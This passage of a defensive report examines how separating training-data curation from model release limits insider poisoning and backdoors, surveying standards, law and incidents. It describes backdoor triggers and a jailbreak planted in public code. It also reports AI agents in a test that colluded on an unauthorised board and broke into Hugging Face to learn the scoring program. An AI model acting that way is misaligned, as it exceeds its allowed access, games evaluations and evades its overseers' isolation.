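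The bank could also update a second copy of the model continuously without letting it decide any real payments. Once a day, a program would compare the copy's decisions with the live model's, and a releaser would put the copy into use only if he could explain the differences. He still couldn't read all the data, but he might notice that the copy had started approving a certain kind of payment. A well-hidden backdoor would pass this comparison unless its trigger appeared in that day's payments.

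### Undoing a bad update

Suppose the support company accepts a poisoned batch in March and finds out in June. Restoring the May model won't help if it also learned from that batch. The company has to go back to the February model, so it needs to have kept a copy.

Going back to February also removes everything useful the model has learned since then. To recover it, the company needs to know which accounts contributed which records, so it can delete the attacker's records and retrain on the rest. This is impossible if the gate removed the account names completely. The program can instead replace each name with a code and keep the list of codes somewhere that neither curators nor production staff can read.

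The company should also exclude answers that the poisoned models gave between March and June. These answers are in the logs, and training on them could teach the new model the same behaviour, possibly even if the text looks harmless.

With continuous updating, the attacker's records may have arrived over several weeks, so there may be no obvious date to roll the model back to. The company needs to save regular copies of the weights. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so 90 daily copies take up about 1.4 terabytes, which is fairly cheap to store. Finding the last clean copy is harder. If the company knows the trigger, it can test the copies for it one after another, but if it knows only that an account was fake, it has to go back to the day before that account's first record.

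Repairing the current model might be quicker than retraining an old one. OWASP describes a method called selective amnesia, which trains the model on clean examples with random labels until it forgets both its normal task and the backdoor. The model is then taught its normal task again. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger, and the method was about 30 times faster than training from scratch on a standard set of handwritten digits. A large language model would have far more to relearn than a digit classifier, so the support company would be safer restoring the February model while it prepares a clean replacement.

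## What do standards, laws and developers' own policies require?

The support company can adopt all of these controls voluntarily, or only those its customers, auditors and regulators ask for. The main security standards have fairly firm requirements for separate environments and restricted access. They are vaguer about whether the engineer who edits the training data may also approve it, as she must for her refund trick to work.

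In standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. Even a requirement binds a company only if the company claims to meet the standard, or if a contract or regulator obliges it to.

### A European standard with a role for data

*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) is a European security standard for AI from the standards body ETSI. National bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and withdraw any conflicting standards of their own. It applies to AI intended for deployment, not to systems that academics build purely for research.

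ETSI assigns responsibilities by role. A developer creates or adapts a model, a system operator deploys and maintains it, and a data custodian controls the permissions and integrity of the data. This closely resembles the division between curators and releasers, but ETSI allows one entity to hold several roles and gives the example of a business that both creates and deploys a model. Developers and data custodians can also be individuals, so the support company's engineer could be both. Assigning these roles therefore doesn't prevent one person from doing every task.

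ETSI is stricter about environments. It says developers "shall" create dedicated environments for development and tuning, with technical controls that separate them and enforce least privilege. It allows training data that isn't based on public sources only in the training and development environments. The support company therefore couldn't leave its 10,000 examples on a live server, but it could still give the engineer an account in every environment.

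This rule is awkward for feedback data, because support tickets start out in the production system. The company would presumably treat the cleaned copy as training data and the originals as customer records.

Several other requirements would help the company investigate poisoning:

- Developers must keep an audit trail covering models, datasets and prompts.
- Developers, operators and data custodians must have tools to track, authenticate and manage versions of their assets.
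- They must check and clean data, and do so again when they revise a model in response to user feedback.
- Developers must document where public training data came from and how they obtained it, because they may discover poison only after training, if at all. ETSI recommends recording each page's web address and the time of collection.

The engineer has permission to edit the data, so she could write her refund conversations without breaking the access rules. The audit trail would record the edit under her name, but that helps only if somebody later becomes suspicious. ETSI comes closest to asking for a second person when it recommends independent security testers, but the testers wouldn't know the trigger.

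### The ISO controls

Auditors certify companies' information security against the international standard ISO/IEC 27001, and ISO/IEC 27002 gives guidance on its controls. Control 5.3, on segregation of duties, aims to stop one person from committing, concealing and justifying an improper act, according to *What is Control 5.3 Segregation of Duties?*, a summary by the compliance-software vendor ISMS.online. The 2022 edition of the guidance added a list of activities to divide between people, most of which have a close equivalent in training a model.

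| Activities to divide | Equivalent at the support company |
|---|---|
| Initiating, approving and carrying out a change | Proposing an edit to the dataset, approving it and adding it to the snapshot |
| Requesting, approving and setting up access | Asking for write access to the data, agreeing to it and changing the permissions |
| Designing, writing and reviewing code | Writing the filter or training script and reviewing it |
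| Developing software and administering production | Training the model and running the live service |
| Using applications and administering databases | Labelling examples and administering the data store |
| Designing, auditing and assuring security controls | Setting up the approval rule and checking that it works |

Applied this way, control 5.3 would stop the refund trick. But the company has to decide for itself that an edit to a support conversation counts as "a change". An auditor used to ordinary software might check who approves code but overlook the training examples.

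According to ISMS.online, the control also lets small organisations that can't divide the duties use activity monitoring, audit trails and management supervision instead. A support company with three engineers could reasonably claim this exception. The engineer could then put her poisoned model into service, and the company would have to detect the poisoning afterwards. Dynamic separation, in which nobody may approve a batch they edited, would be safer and needs only two people.

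The contents list in Standards Australia's *AS/NZS ISO/IEC 27002:2022* (2022) gives the title of control 8.31 as "Separation of development, test and production environments". The title lists no separate environment for training, so training would normally count as development. OWASP thinks this control only partly fits AI.

Compliance vendors quote the main sentence of ISO 27001 control 8.31 in two ways. Cloudaware's *8.31 Separation of development, test and production environments* says the three environments "shall be separated and secured", while High Table's *ISO 27001:2022 Annex A 8.31 Separation of Development, Test and Production Environments* has "should". The difference probably arises because ISO/IEC 27001 uses "shall" for its controls and ISO/IEC 27002 uses "should" in its guidance. Even under the "shall" wording, a company seeking certification selects controls according to its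 risks and can leave one out if it justifies the decision. According to High Table, the separation can also be virtual, so the company doesn't have to buy separate machines.

### NIST's advice for AI developers

In July 2024, NIST published SP 800-218A, which supplements its general advice on secure software development with guidance on AI models. It is for companies that produce models, companies that build them into products, and buyers. NIST describes it as a starting point rather than a checklist and expects organisations to adapt or omit items according to risk.

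NIST gives high priority to separating and protecting each development environment, including the one used for training. It gives the same priority to protecting all training data from unauthorised access and modification, and to analysing the data for signs of poisoning before use. It gives medium priority to tracking where the data came from. NIST lists human examination of the data only as something to "consider", a weaker category than a recommendation.

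NIST recommends extra protections for model weights in proportion to the risk. Its examples include encryption, digital signatures and "multi-party authorization", which means that more than one person must authorise an action. NIST doesn't repeat the multi-party authorization example in its advice on training data.

This difference matters because training turns data into weights. Suppose the support company requires two signatures before anyone can open or replace the weights directly. The engineer can't steal or swap the model, but she can still edit the conversations, and the approved training job will then change the weights. NIST also recommends keeping weights separate from training data, which limits what a thief can reach from one place but doesn't stop the engineer from changing the weights through the data.

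Elsewhere, NIST does ask for a qualified reviewer who had no part in designing the software to check that the design meets its security requirements. The support company could apply the same rule to datasets by requiring a reviewer who did not help write the examples.

The document's scope may explain some of the gaps. NIST excludes from it the deployment and operation of AI systems and most data governance and management. Separating curation from deployment involves both areas, so a company would need other guidance for much of it.

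### Signed edits and the lone insider

The guidance that CISA announced in its 2025 alert is *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote with CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It makes recommendations, mainly to organisations that use AI in their daily work, and covers training data in more detail than NIST does.

The agencies recommend an append-only record of every change to the data, protected by digital signatures, partly so that "no single entity can undetectably manipulate the data". Whoever changes a dataset should sign the new version. The company should check the database's certificate before each training run and, if the check fails, abort the run and audit the whole database. The agencies also tell organisations to protect data against insider threats from the moment it arrives, and to handle user feedback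 as securely as other training data.

These measures would stop the engineer from changing a conversation secretly, but she could still change it openly. If she signed her own edit, it would enter the record and pass the certificate check. If the company also required the approver's signature, the same system could enforce two-person approval with little extra work.

Some of the advice is weaker against backdoors. NSA and its partners suggest that gradual changes in a model's performance probably come from changing inputs, while abrupt changes are more likely to come from an attack. But a backdoor may not change performance until someone uses its trigger. They also suggest adding clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples. That may help against poison that makes a model worse in general, but Souly and colleagues found that extra clean data did little to weaken simple backdoors.

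The agencies also want data buyers to consider requiring a formal certificate that the data contains nothing known to be compromised. A vendor could honestly sign such a certificate for a batch that contains undetected poison.

### A US control with a blank to fill in

NIST also keeps a catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, which US federal agencies must use. Open Security Architecture's *AC-05 Separation of Duties* states that one of these controls, AC-5, requires an organisation to identify and document the duties that need separating, then set up access permissions to support the separation. According to the accompanying guidance, this protects against people abusing their authorised privileges, and staff who administer access shouldn't also administer audit functions.

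AC-5 requires separation of duties but leaves each organization to specify which duties to separate. An agency could list payments and payroll, leave out training data, and still have a documented list.

NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* includes AC-5 in its moderate and high sets of controls but not in its low set. Agencies rate the harm that would follow if a system lost each of confidentiality, integrity and availability, and the highest of the three ratings decides which set applies.

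Suppose an agency ran a service like the support company's and rated the harm from poisoned answers as moderate and the harm from a loss of confidentiality or availability as low. The system would be rated moderate, so AC-5 would apply. But if the agency treated its training environment as a separate system and rated it low because no customer uses it, AC-5 would apply to the live service but not to the training environment, where the poison enters. The integrity rating for training should reflect what the finished model can do, including paying out refunds.

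Even the high set leaves out two controls that would help:

- "Dual authorization", which is NIST's name for two-person approval, isn't in any of the sets.
- "One-way flow mechanisms", which could enforce the one-way gate for feedback data, aren't in any of them either.

NIST acknowledges that its control sets don't assume insider threats, and expects that an organisation facing them will probably need more controls. The moderate set includes separation of duties, which offers some protection against insiders, but an agency worried about the engineer should also add dual authorization. NIST also warns that small organisations may lack the resources that the sets assume.

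### The unfinished overlays

NIST is writing "overlays" that adapt this catalogue to AI. It renamed the project on 20 October 2026 because an executive order of 29 September required US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The project's page is now titled *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, but older documents keep the old name.

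NIST's January 2026 outline for predictive AI is the most detailed text so far. NIST gives specific advice on least privilege for people, programs and AI agents. It suggests that organisations consider giving each training pipeline a unique identity and restricting service accounts to particular datasets and models. It also proposes controls on who may make changes, separate test environments, and records of where components came from.

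Separation of duties (AC-5) isn't on NIST's list. It is included only because NIST assumes that the organisation already has the moderate set of controls, an assumption it planned to revisit. AC-5's place in that set can't fully explain why the list omits it, because least privilege is in the set too, and NIST still lists it and explains how to apply it to AI. NIST describes the list as incomplete, so it may not have reached AC-5 yet.

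If the final overlay emphasised least privilege and gave little attention to AC-5 (separation of duties), the engineer could still pass, because her job needs all of her permissions.

NIST had aimed to publish the first full drafts for comment by the end of June 2026. In late October, the project page still had only a concept paper from August 2025 and the January outline. A planned volume for AI developers will probably matter more for training data, but NIST doesn't expect to finish the series until 2027.

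### How the documents compare

| Document | Who it applies to | What it asks for | Training data or weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETSI's AI standard | Developers, operators and data custodians that adopt it | Requires separate environments; lets one entity hold several roles | Both |
| ISO/IEC 27002, control 5.3 | Any organisation | Recommends dividing duties; allows monitoring instead in small organisations | Neither by name; data if the company counts edits as changes |
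| ISO/IEC 27002, control 8.31 | Any organisation | Recommends separate development, test and production environments | Neither by name |
| NIST SP 800-218A | Producers and buyers of AI models and systems | Recommends separate environments; suggests multi-party authorization for weights | Both, with the stronger approval rule for weights |
| NSA and partners | Mainly organisations that use AI | Recommend signed changes; imply separation by aiming to prevent undetected changes by one party | Mainly training data |
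| NIST SP 800-53, moderate set | US federal systems rated moderate | Requires separation of duties, but the agency chooses the duties | Neither by name |
| NIST's draft overlay | Organisations using predictive AI | Proposes least privilege and change restrictions; assumes separation of duties | Both |

A company could combine the firmest parts of these documents by using separate environments as ETSI describes, dividing duties under AC-5, and requiring dual authorization to approve datasets. The support company's AC-5 entry could list the pairs of duties that one person must not combine, such as editing a batch and approving it.

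An auditor could then test the rule by asking the engineer to submit a harmless batch and try to approve it herself. If she can, the company has documented the separation but isn't enforcing it.

### What the law adds

A law can make some of this compulsory, but it may specify the result rather than the method. Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, names data poisoning and requires measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate the training data of high-risk systems. Article 10 covers how providers of these systems manage their data, including collection, labelling and cleaning. The Act's duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet.

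A model that screens job applicants is generally high-risk under the Act, while a chatbot that handles refunds usually isn't. The screening model's provider could cite separation of duties as one of its measures against poisoning, alongside filters and tests. The words "where appropriate" make it debatable whether the provider needs all of these measures.

ETSI notes that those it calls developers can be "providers" under the Act, and those it calls system operators can be "deployers", the Act's term for organisations that use an AI system. An operator that changes a system can also become a provider. These legal roles identify which organisation is answerable for a system, but an organisation where one engineer does everything still has to divide her work itself.

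### Reading a developer's own policy

AI developers also make promises in their security policies and safety reports. A promise of two-person approval does little to prevent poisoning unless the developer specifies what needs approval. If the rule covers access to weights, it mainly protects against theft and direct tampering. To stop the refund trick, the rule has to cover changes to training data, and the system has to prevent people from approving their own changes.

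A promise to protect data from "unauthorised" changes needs the same scrutiny, because an insider's changes are usually authorised. It matters who can authorise changes, and whether an executive can do so alone when a release is late.

A customer also needs to know whether anyone outside the company has checked. An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate shows that an auditor examined the company's security management, but only within a stated scope, which might include the customer database and leave out the training cluster. The customer can ask for that scope and for the statement of applicability, which lists the controls the company has adopted and explains why it left out the others. If the training systems are in scope and control 5.3 applies to them, the customer can ask how the auditor tested it.

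## What do incidents and tests on AI systems show?

An auditor can find out whether the support company enforces its approval rule, but not how much poisoning the rule prevents. To measure that, researchers would have to run the same attacks against two versions of a company, one that divides the duties and one that gives them all to a single engineer. Souly et al. and Hu et al. varied the poison, the models and the training, but not the division of duties. They put the poison into the dataset themselves, without needing a person's approval. Banerjee and Aarne propose exercises that could provide the comparison, but they report no results.

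Some experiments come close to testing this separation by comparing how well people with different access can find a hidden behaviour. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams that had the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only question the model, failed. Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models to favour a particular person or organisation under narrow conditions. Direct questioning never exposed this loyalty, even when the auditors knew roughly what kind to look for.

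So a person who approves a release after seeing only the finished model is probably a weak check, and the support company's evaluator should be able to read the training data. The evidence is limited, though, because only one of Marks and colleagues' four teams lacked the data, and all four knew there was something to find. These experiments also don't measure whether a second person would have kept the poisoned data out. The only evidence from AI companies on that question is a few incidents.

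### Two court cases in Beijing

ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, dismissed an intern named Tian Keyu in August 2024 for interfering with the training of AI models. Wang and Jin report in *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m* that the company accused him of altering code in June and July of that year to disrupt the training. ByteDance sued him for 8 million yuan and a public apology.

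Much of what people repeat about the case is rumour. Social media posts claimed that the losses were in the millions of dollars and that the attack involved more than 8,000 graphics processors. ByteDance called these claims "seriously exaggerated", according to NDTV's *TikTok Maker Bytedance Sues Intern For AI Breach, Seeks 9 Crore*. Lv notes in *TikTok Owner ByteDance Confirms Intern Sabotaged AI Model Training* that the story that Tian used malware from the model-sharing site Hugging Face also comes from online rumours.

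Tian gives a different account. He told Bloomberg in October 2026 that he had shut down another intern's program to free computing power for other researchers, which he admitted was wrong. According to IT之家's *挑战李飞飞*, a Chinese summary of the interview, the court found that he had breached his contract and ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan, about 6% of the damages ByteDance wanted, and to forfeit all his wages. ByteDance had sued him for a tort rather than a breach of contract, as 联合早报's *字节跳动前实习生田柯宇初创企业募资3000万美元* notes. A breach of contract fits either account, so the ruling doesn't settle whether he tampered with code.

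Separating data curation from deployment would have made no difference, because neither account involves poisoned data or a released model. In both, one person could interfere with another person's training run. If ByteDance is right, a launcher that accepts only reviewed code would have made the tampering harder. By Tian's account, two rules would have been enough: researchers can stop only their own jobs, and an administrator settles disputes over computing power.

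The other case ended in a prison sentence. An engineer surnamed Wang joined a Beijing technology company in 2024 to work on AI-generated short dramas. According to 星岛头条's *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026), a Hong Kong news report, his department told its staff three times that summer to move their files to a new cluster of servers, after which they would lose the right to use the old one. Wang confirmed he had seen the message.

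On 3 September his old login still worked. He looked for his department's folder on the old cluster and found nothing. He tried to list the AI games department's files, and when the system was slow to respond, he used full administrator rights to delete everything in the directory and went home. When maintenance staff noticed 17 hours later, the command had erased 89 terabytes, including training material the games department had collected over several years and models it had built.

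Wang said he had thought the files were useless, but prosecutors concluded that he wanted space to run an outside acquaintance's model on the company's machines. According to 长江云新闻's *一条代码17小时删掉公司89TB的AI模型及训练数据* (2026), a court sentenced him to five years and ten months and ordered him to pay about 204,000 yuan, and he lost his appeal on 26 June 2026. 每日经济新闻's *北京首例破坏AI模型刑案落槌* (2026), citing China's highest prosecution office, calls this Beijing's first criminal case over damage to AI models.

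Wang deleted training data without trying to change how a model behaves, so this wasn't data poisoning. It is still relevant because an account that can delete another department's training data can presumably edit it too. The company had told staff to stop using the old servers but had left at least one of their accounts working. Cancelling that account would have stopped him. Write-once storage would have protected the files even with the account active, unless his administrator rights also let him change the storage settings.

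Wang's deletion was also far easier to notice than poison would be. The 250 poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues used total roughly two megabytes of text, about one part in 45 million of the 89 terabytes Wang deleted. Maintenance staff took 17 hours to notice the deletion, so they won't notice a two-megabyte edit unless something other than the machines' performance alerts them.

### Grok's instructions

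xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, twice blamed its own staff in 2025 for unauthorised changes to its chatbot Grok. Both changes were to the system prompt. In February, users found a line that told Grok to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. One of xAI's co-founders said that an employee had added it without asking anyone. In May, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI said that somebody had changed the prompt in the early hours of 14 May and had got round the company's review process.

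Neither change touched the training data, and xAI could undo each one by editing the prompt, so stopping the people who release models from changing the data would not have helped. A system that required a second approval for every prompt change probably would have helped. xAI already had a review process in May, but one person bypassed it. The company then promised to add checks against such bypasses, set up round-the-clock monitoring and publish the prompts.

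This account comes entirely from xAI, which didn't name the people responsible, so outsiders can't tell whether they acted alone or on a senior person's instructions. If they were following instructions, a stricter approval rule would help only if the senior person couldn't override it.

Users noticed the May change quickly because the replies were strange. If the same person had instead added examples to Grok's post-training data, the effect might have appeared weeks later, along with the effects of many other changes. There would also have been no single line of text to find and delete.

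### Open doors at Microsoft and Hugging Face

In 2023, security researchers reported two cases in which strangers could have changed AI developers' files. The security company Wiz found that a link Microsoft researchers had published for downloading image-recognition models gave full control over a storage account with 38 terabytes of data. Another security company, Lasso, searched public code for Hugging Face access tokens, which work like passwords, and found 1,681 that were still valid. Tokens belonging to 655 users allowed changes to files, and some gave control over the download pages for well-known models, including Meta's Llama 2.

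These findings show that the access existed, not that anybody misused it. Least privilege would have solved Microsoft's problem, since people who only download a file don't need permission to change it. Some of the Hugging Face users needed to publish new versions. For them, two-person approval would have limited the harm, because a thief with one token could have proposed a poisoned version but not published it.

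In July 2026, somebody broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI later found that its AI agents had probably done it during a cybersecurity test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked.

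It is unclear whether the agents altered any dataset. They didn't need to change anyone's training data to learn how a scoring program works, but that motive doesn't rule out tampering. Hugging Face's users could check by comparing the hashes of datasets they downloaded before the attack with those of the current versions. A company that trains only on its own approved snapshot, taken before the attack, would be safe from any later change.

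If one AI agent edits a dataset and another approves it, the company is relying on the two not to cooperate. In the breach, OpenAI's agents talked to each other without permission. The company therefore has to block every channel through which the two agents could exchange messages, including shared files, in addition to giving them separate accounts and instructions.

### Poison from the public web

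Banerjee and Aarne write that attacks on AI integrity "are already happening in the wild". They cite a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, who placed malicious text in public code repositories. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, supposedly trained its R1 model on this text, and users could then get past the model's safety rules.

Banerjee and Aarne cite an account that Pliny co-wrote, so the claim comes from the person who says the attack worked. People often get past a model's safety rules with cleverly worded prompts, even if nobody has tampered with its training. A model connected to a search engine can also find such a prompt online and follow it. To rule out these explanations, someone would have to show that the planted files were in R1's training data and that a similar model trained without them didn't respond to the same prompts. DeepSeek hasn't published the training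 data. The attack is plausible because a few hundred documents can plant a simple backdoor, but this case doesn't confirm that anyone has done it to a major commercial model.

Dividing duties inside DeepSeek would have had little effect, because the attacker didn't need an account there. The planted text would have arrived with millions of other files, too many for any approver to read. The relevant defences are filtering files and recording where each one came from.

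Poison Fountain, a project launched in January 2026, also tries to poison training data from outside AI companies. Its organisers ask website owners to feed corrupted material, such as code with subtle errors, to the programs that collect data for these companies. The organisers are anonymous. They say that some of them work for AI companies, but there is little other evidence of this.

Activists in the "poison AI" movement aim to make models worse in general. Halder and colleagues found that this kind of damage grows with the poisoned share of the data, so the activists would need to corrupt a substantial part of what a company collects. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* points out that companies filter and review their data, which makes commercial models harder to poison than activists may hope. Hospitals and banks may be easier targets because their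 models often use narrower datasets with fewer checks.

If the organisers really are insiders, the larger danger comes from the knowledge and access their jobs give them. An employee who knows how her company's filters work could write web pages that get past them, and she wouldn't need to misuse her account to do it. Separation of duties would matter most if she could also edit the filtered data.

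### What separation would have changed

| Case | What changed | How it came to light | Effect of dividing duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, 2024 | A training run; the two sides disagree about how | Unclear | None from separating data and release; tighter permissions within training might have prevented it |
| Deleted files in Beijing, 2024 | Stored training data and models | Maintenance staff noticed after 17 hours | None unless the company also cancelled old accounts |
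| Grok, 2025 | The live system prompt, twice | Users noticed | Enforced approval of prompt changes would probably have prevented it |
| Exposed credentials, 2023 | Nothing, as far as anyone has shown | Security researchers looked for them | A second approver would have limited what a thief could publish |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | Unclear whether any dataset changed | Hugging Face disclosed the attack | An earlier approved snapshot would protect a company that uses the data |
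| DeepSeek claim, 2025 | Public code, by the attacker's account | The attacker announced it | Little or none |
| Poison Fountain, 2026 | Public web pages | The organisers announced it | Little or none, unless they also use inside access |

None of these is a confirmed case of an insider poisoning training data to plant a hidden behaviour, which is what the engineer with the refund trick would do. The clearest insider cases are failures of permissions or enforcement. Wang kept an account he should have lost, and somebody at xAI bypassed a review. A company that only assigned the duties to different people would still have been open to both.

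### Why few known cases don't mean low risk

The people behind the DeepSeek claim and Poison Fountain announced their own work, which a dishonest insider wouldn't do. Wang's deletion and the May change to Grok were noticed because their effects were obvious. A well-made backdoor has no obvious effect until someone uses it, and even then the company may not recognise it. If the support model pays a refund it shouldn't, staff will probably treat it as an ordinary mistake and correct it.

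An accident of training can also look like tampering. In July 2025, users saw Grok 4 look up Musk's opinions before answering some political questions, which is roughly how a model with a planted loyalty might behave. xAI said the behaviour was unintended and came from information the model had about its maker. Without the training records, an outsider can't easily tell which explanation is right.

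A company that discovers poisoning often has no duty to tell the public. California's law for the largest AI developers, in force since January 2026, requires them to report certain critical incidents to the state. But they have to report an unauthorised change to a model's weights only if the change leads to death or injury. The law doesn't cover a firm the size of the support company.

Both Beijing cases took a long time to become public. ByteDance dismissed Tian in August 2024 but confirmed it only in October, after posts about it had spread on Chinese social media (Fortune, 2024). Wang deleted the files in September 2024, and prosecutors publicised the case 23 months later. Both incidents might have stayed private if the posts hadn't spread and the second company hadn't gone to the police.

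In the United States, fewer cases may reach a court. Banerjee and Aarne expect that prosecutors would use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act against an employee who subverted a model without a foreign government's involvement. As far as they know, no court has yet ruled on using that law against someone like the refund engineer, an authorised employee who subverts a model through legitimate access.

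The number of known cases can't show whether poisoning is rare or common, because nobody has measured how often companies notice it or how often they make it public. If they noticed one poisoning in ten and published one in ten of those, each known case would stand for about 100 real ones. If they noticed half and published half of those, each would stand for about four. Banerjee and Aarne rate insiders as moderately likely to attack, but they base this on a judgement of motive and opportunity rather than a measured frequency.

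Counting incidents could also make separation look harmful. A company that separates curation from deployment and logs every edit will probably find more tampering than a company that keeps no logs, even if less occurs. In a survey of both, separation could easily appear to be associated with more poisoning.

Banerjee and Aarne want the US Department of Homeland Security to set up a centre where AI developers, data centre operators and security agencies would share reports of attacks. They note that existing exemptions from competition law may not protect companies that tell each other about data poisoning, so the department would have to provide an explicit one. The centre would help companies recognise attacks that others had seen, but it would not reveal poisoning that nobody had noticed.

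### An experiment that would measure the control

An experiment avoids this problem because the organisers know about every attempt. Authorised testers with different permissions would try to get harmless marked data into a model. The data might teach the model to answer a meaningless phrase, such as "violet lighthouse parcel", with a particular polite sentence. A referee from outside the company would keep a list of the marked examples. The company would run the resulting models on a copy of the live service that has no customers, then delete them.

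The support company could compare four arrangements.

| Arrangement | What the tester can do without help | What could stop the tester |
|---|---|---|
| No separation | Edit, approve, train and release | The usual test questions |
| Second approver for data | Edit, train and release | The approver and the test questions |
| Full separation | Edit | The approver, the signed snapshot and training configuration, a separate evaluator and a separate releaser |
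| Full separation with a stolen account | Edit and approve | Everything in the row above except the approver |

The last arrangement represents both account theft and collusion, because an approver who colludes gives the engineer the same power as a stolen account. The second row may be hardly better than the first, because the tester still controls the training run.

The organisers should assign testers to arrangements at random and give them all the same amount of time. Approvers should know that tests take place but not when, and should receive the marked batches among their ordinary work. Otherwise they will read more carefully than usual, and the control will look more effective than it is.

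The experiment would measure three things:

- **Success:** the share of attempts in which a released model shows the marked behaviour.
- **Detection:** the share of attempts that somebody notices, and at which step.
- **Delay:** the time from the first marked edit until somebody notices it.

The organisers have to include undetected attempts when they compare delays. If one arrangement catches 5% of attempts within an hour and another catches 80% within a week, an average over only the detected attempts would favour the first. The organisers should also record how many hours the approvers spend and how many honest batches they reject, because an approver could stop all the poison by rejecting every batch.

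The number of attempts needed depends on how much difference separation makes. If testers succeed at a rate p₁ without separation and p₂ with it, the number of attempts for each arrangement is about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The constant 7.85 gives the experiment an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

| Success without separation | Success with separation | Attempts per arrangement |
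|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | about 17 |
| 90% | 70% | about 59 |
| 90% | 80% | about 196 |

A large effect would show up quickly, but the support company couldn't detect a small one by itself. It has only a few people who could act as approvers, and 59 attempts against the same person aren't 59 independent tests, since that person may learn what to look for. Several companies would have to pool their results to detect a small effect. Even if all 20 attempts against an arrangement failed, the true success rate could be as high as 14%.

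Computing costs shouldn't be a serious obstacle to testing attacks on fine-tuning, because each run on 10,000 conversations is short. But Banerjee and Aarne are uncertain how to test attacks on pre-training, partly because the poison has to survive all the later training. If testers poisoned a real pre-training run and nobody could remove the effects, the developer might have to start again at enormous expense.

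Their proposal for government-led exercises already includes much of what the experiment needs. Intelligence agency teams would try to break into training data stores and computing clusters. Private security firms would start with some access and try to poison models on isolated test systems. Early rounds would give the attackers full access, knowledge of the defences and plenty of time, and later rounds would remove these advantages. One or two companies would volunteer at first, and by the third year the government could require developers with large federal contracts to take part.

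Banerjee and Aarne designed the exercises to find the weakest defences that still stop an attack. If the organisers reduce access, knowledge and time together, they won't be able to tell which reduction stopped the attackers. To measure the effect of separating duties, they would have to change only the permissions.

Dividing the work between two kinds of teams also means that no team tests the whole attack, and defeating separation may take both a stolen account and well-made poison. The organisers could estimate the whole attack's success rate by multiplying the two results. For example, if the first teams obtained an approver's account in 30% of attempts, and the second teams succeeded in 80% of attempts when given one, the whole attack would work about 24% of the time. This assumes that the accounts the first teams stole were as useful as the ones the second teams received.

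The proposal is modelled on Eligible Receiver 97, a classified US exercise in which a National Security Agency team attacked military networks using only publicly available tools. The weaknesses it exposed contributed to the eventual creation of US Cyber Command. Banerjee and Aarne want the results of the AI exercises classified too, with anonymised lessons for the participating companies. Detailed attack methods may need to stay secret, but publishing how often attacks succeeded under each arrangement would give an attacker little help, and smaller companies would need those rates to decide whether a second approver is worth adding.

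## What does the record in accounting, software and nuclear security show?

Until somebody runs that experiment, the closest evidence comes from accounting, software and nuclear security, which have divided sensitive work and used second checks for much longer. Researchers have studied how these arrangements fail, but none of the studies involves training data, and most compare organisations that also differ in other ways.

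### What fraud examiners report

Every two years, the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) surveys its members about frauds people committed against their employers. For ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), each examiner described the largest case they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. ACFE received 10,276 responses and could use 2,402 of them. The median loss was $104,000, and a typical fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it.

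The examiners also named the main weakness behind each fraud. In 33% of cases the employer lacked internal controls, in 19% someone overrode existing controls, and in 18% managers hadn't reviewed the work properly. These shares can't show how well controls prevent fraud, because the survey leaves out employers that had no fraud. A third would be a large share if only a tenth of all employers lacked controls, but a small one if half did.

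ACFE also compared the size and duration of frauds at employers with and without each of 18 controls. The median loss was $84,000 where managers regularly reviewed the work and $186,000 where they didn't. Frauds lasted 8 months at employers that carried out surprise audits and 16 months at those that didn't. Separation of duties isn't among the 18 controls. The closest is probably job rotation and compulsory holidays, which put a second person in somebody's job for a while. Employers with this control had a median loss of $65,000, compared with $128,000 for the others.

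All of these comparisons call for caution. Employers with staff support programmes, for example, had a 36% lower median loss, although such programmes don't check anyone's work. The programmes may relieve some of the money troubles that lead people to steal. But employers that pay for them probably differ from the rest in many ways, and the same differences could explain part of the apparent benefit of management review.

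About half of the frauds involved more than one person.

| People involved | Share of cases | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| One | 51% | $55,000 |
| Two | 18% | $125,000 |
| Three or more | 31% | $324,000 |

Collusion this common is a concern for two-person approval, which fails when a dishonest employee finds a partner. However, only 48% of the accomplices were other employees, while 29% were vendors and 11% were customers. An employee who takes bribes from a vendor still has to get past her approver. The high share of collusion may also be a sign that controls work, since stopping people who act alone leaves mostly groups among the remaining cases. And the examiners reported their largest cases, which would favour groups if groups steal more. The table therefore doesn't mean that half of all approvers would agree to cheat.

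Fraud is also easier to discover than poisoned data. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, and more than half of those tips came from employees. In 39% of cases the thief was living beyond their means, which colleagues can see. The engineer with the refund trick leaves no gap in the accounts and has no extra money to spend until somebody uses her order code.

### Weak controls and later fraud

A better design is to start with companies whose controls are weak and see what happens to them. Since 2004, US law has required auditors of larger listed companies to report "material weaknesses", which are serious flaws in a company's controls over financial reporting. Donelson, Ege and McInnis (2017), in *Internal Control Weaknesses and Financial Reporting Fraud*, asked whether accounting fraud was more likely to come to light later at companies with reported weaknesses.

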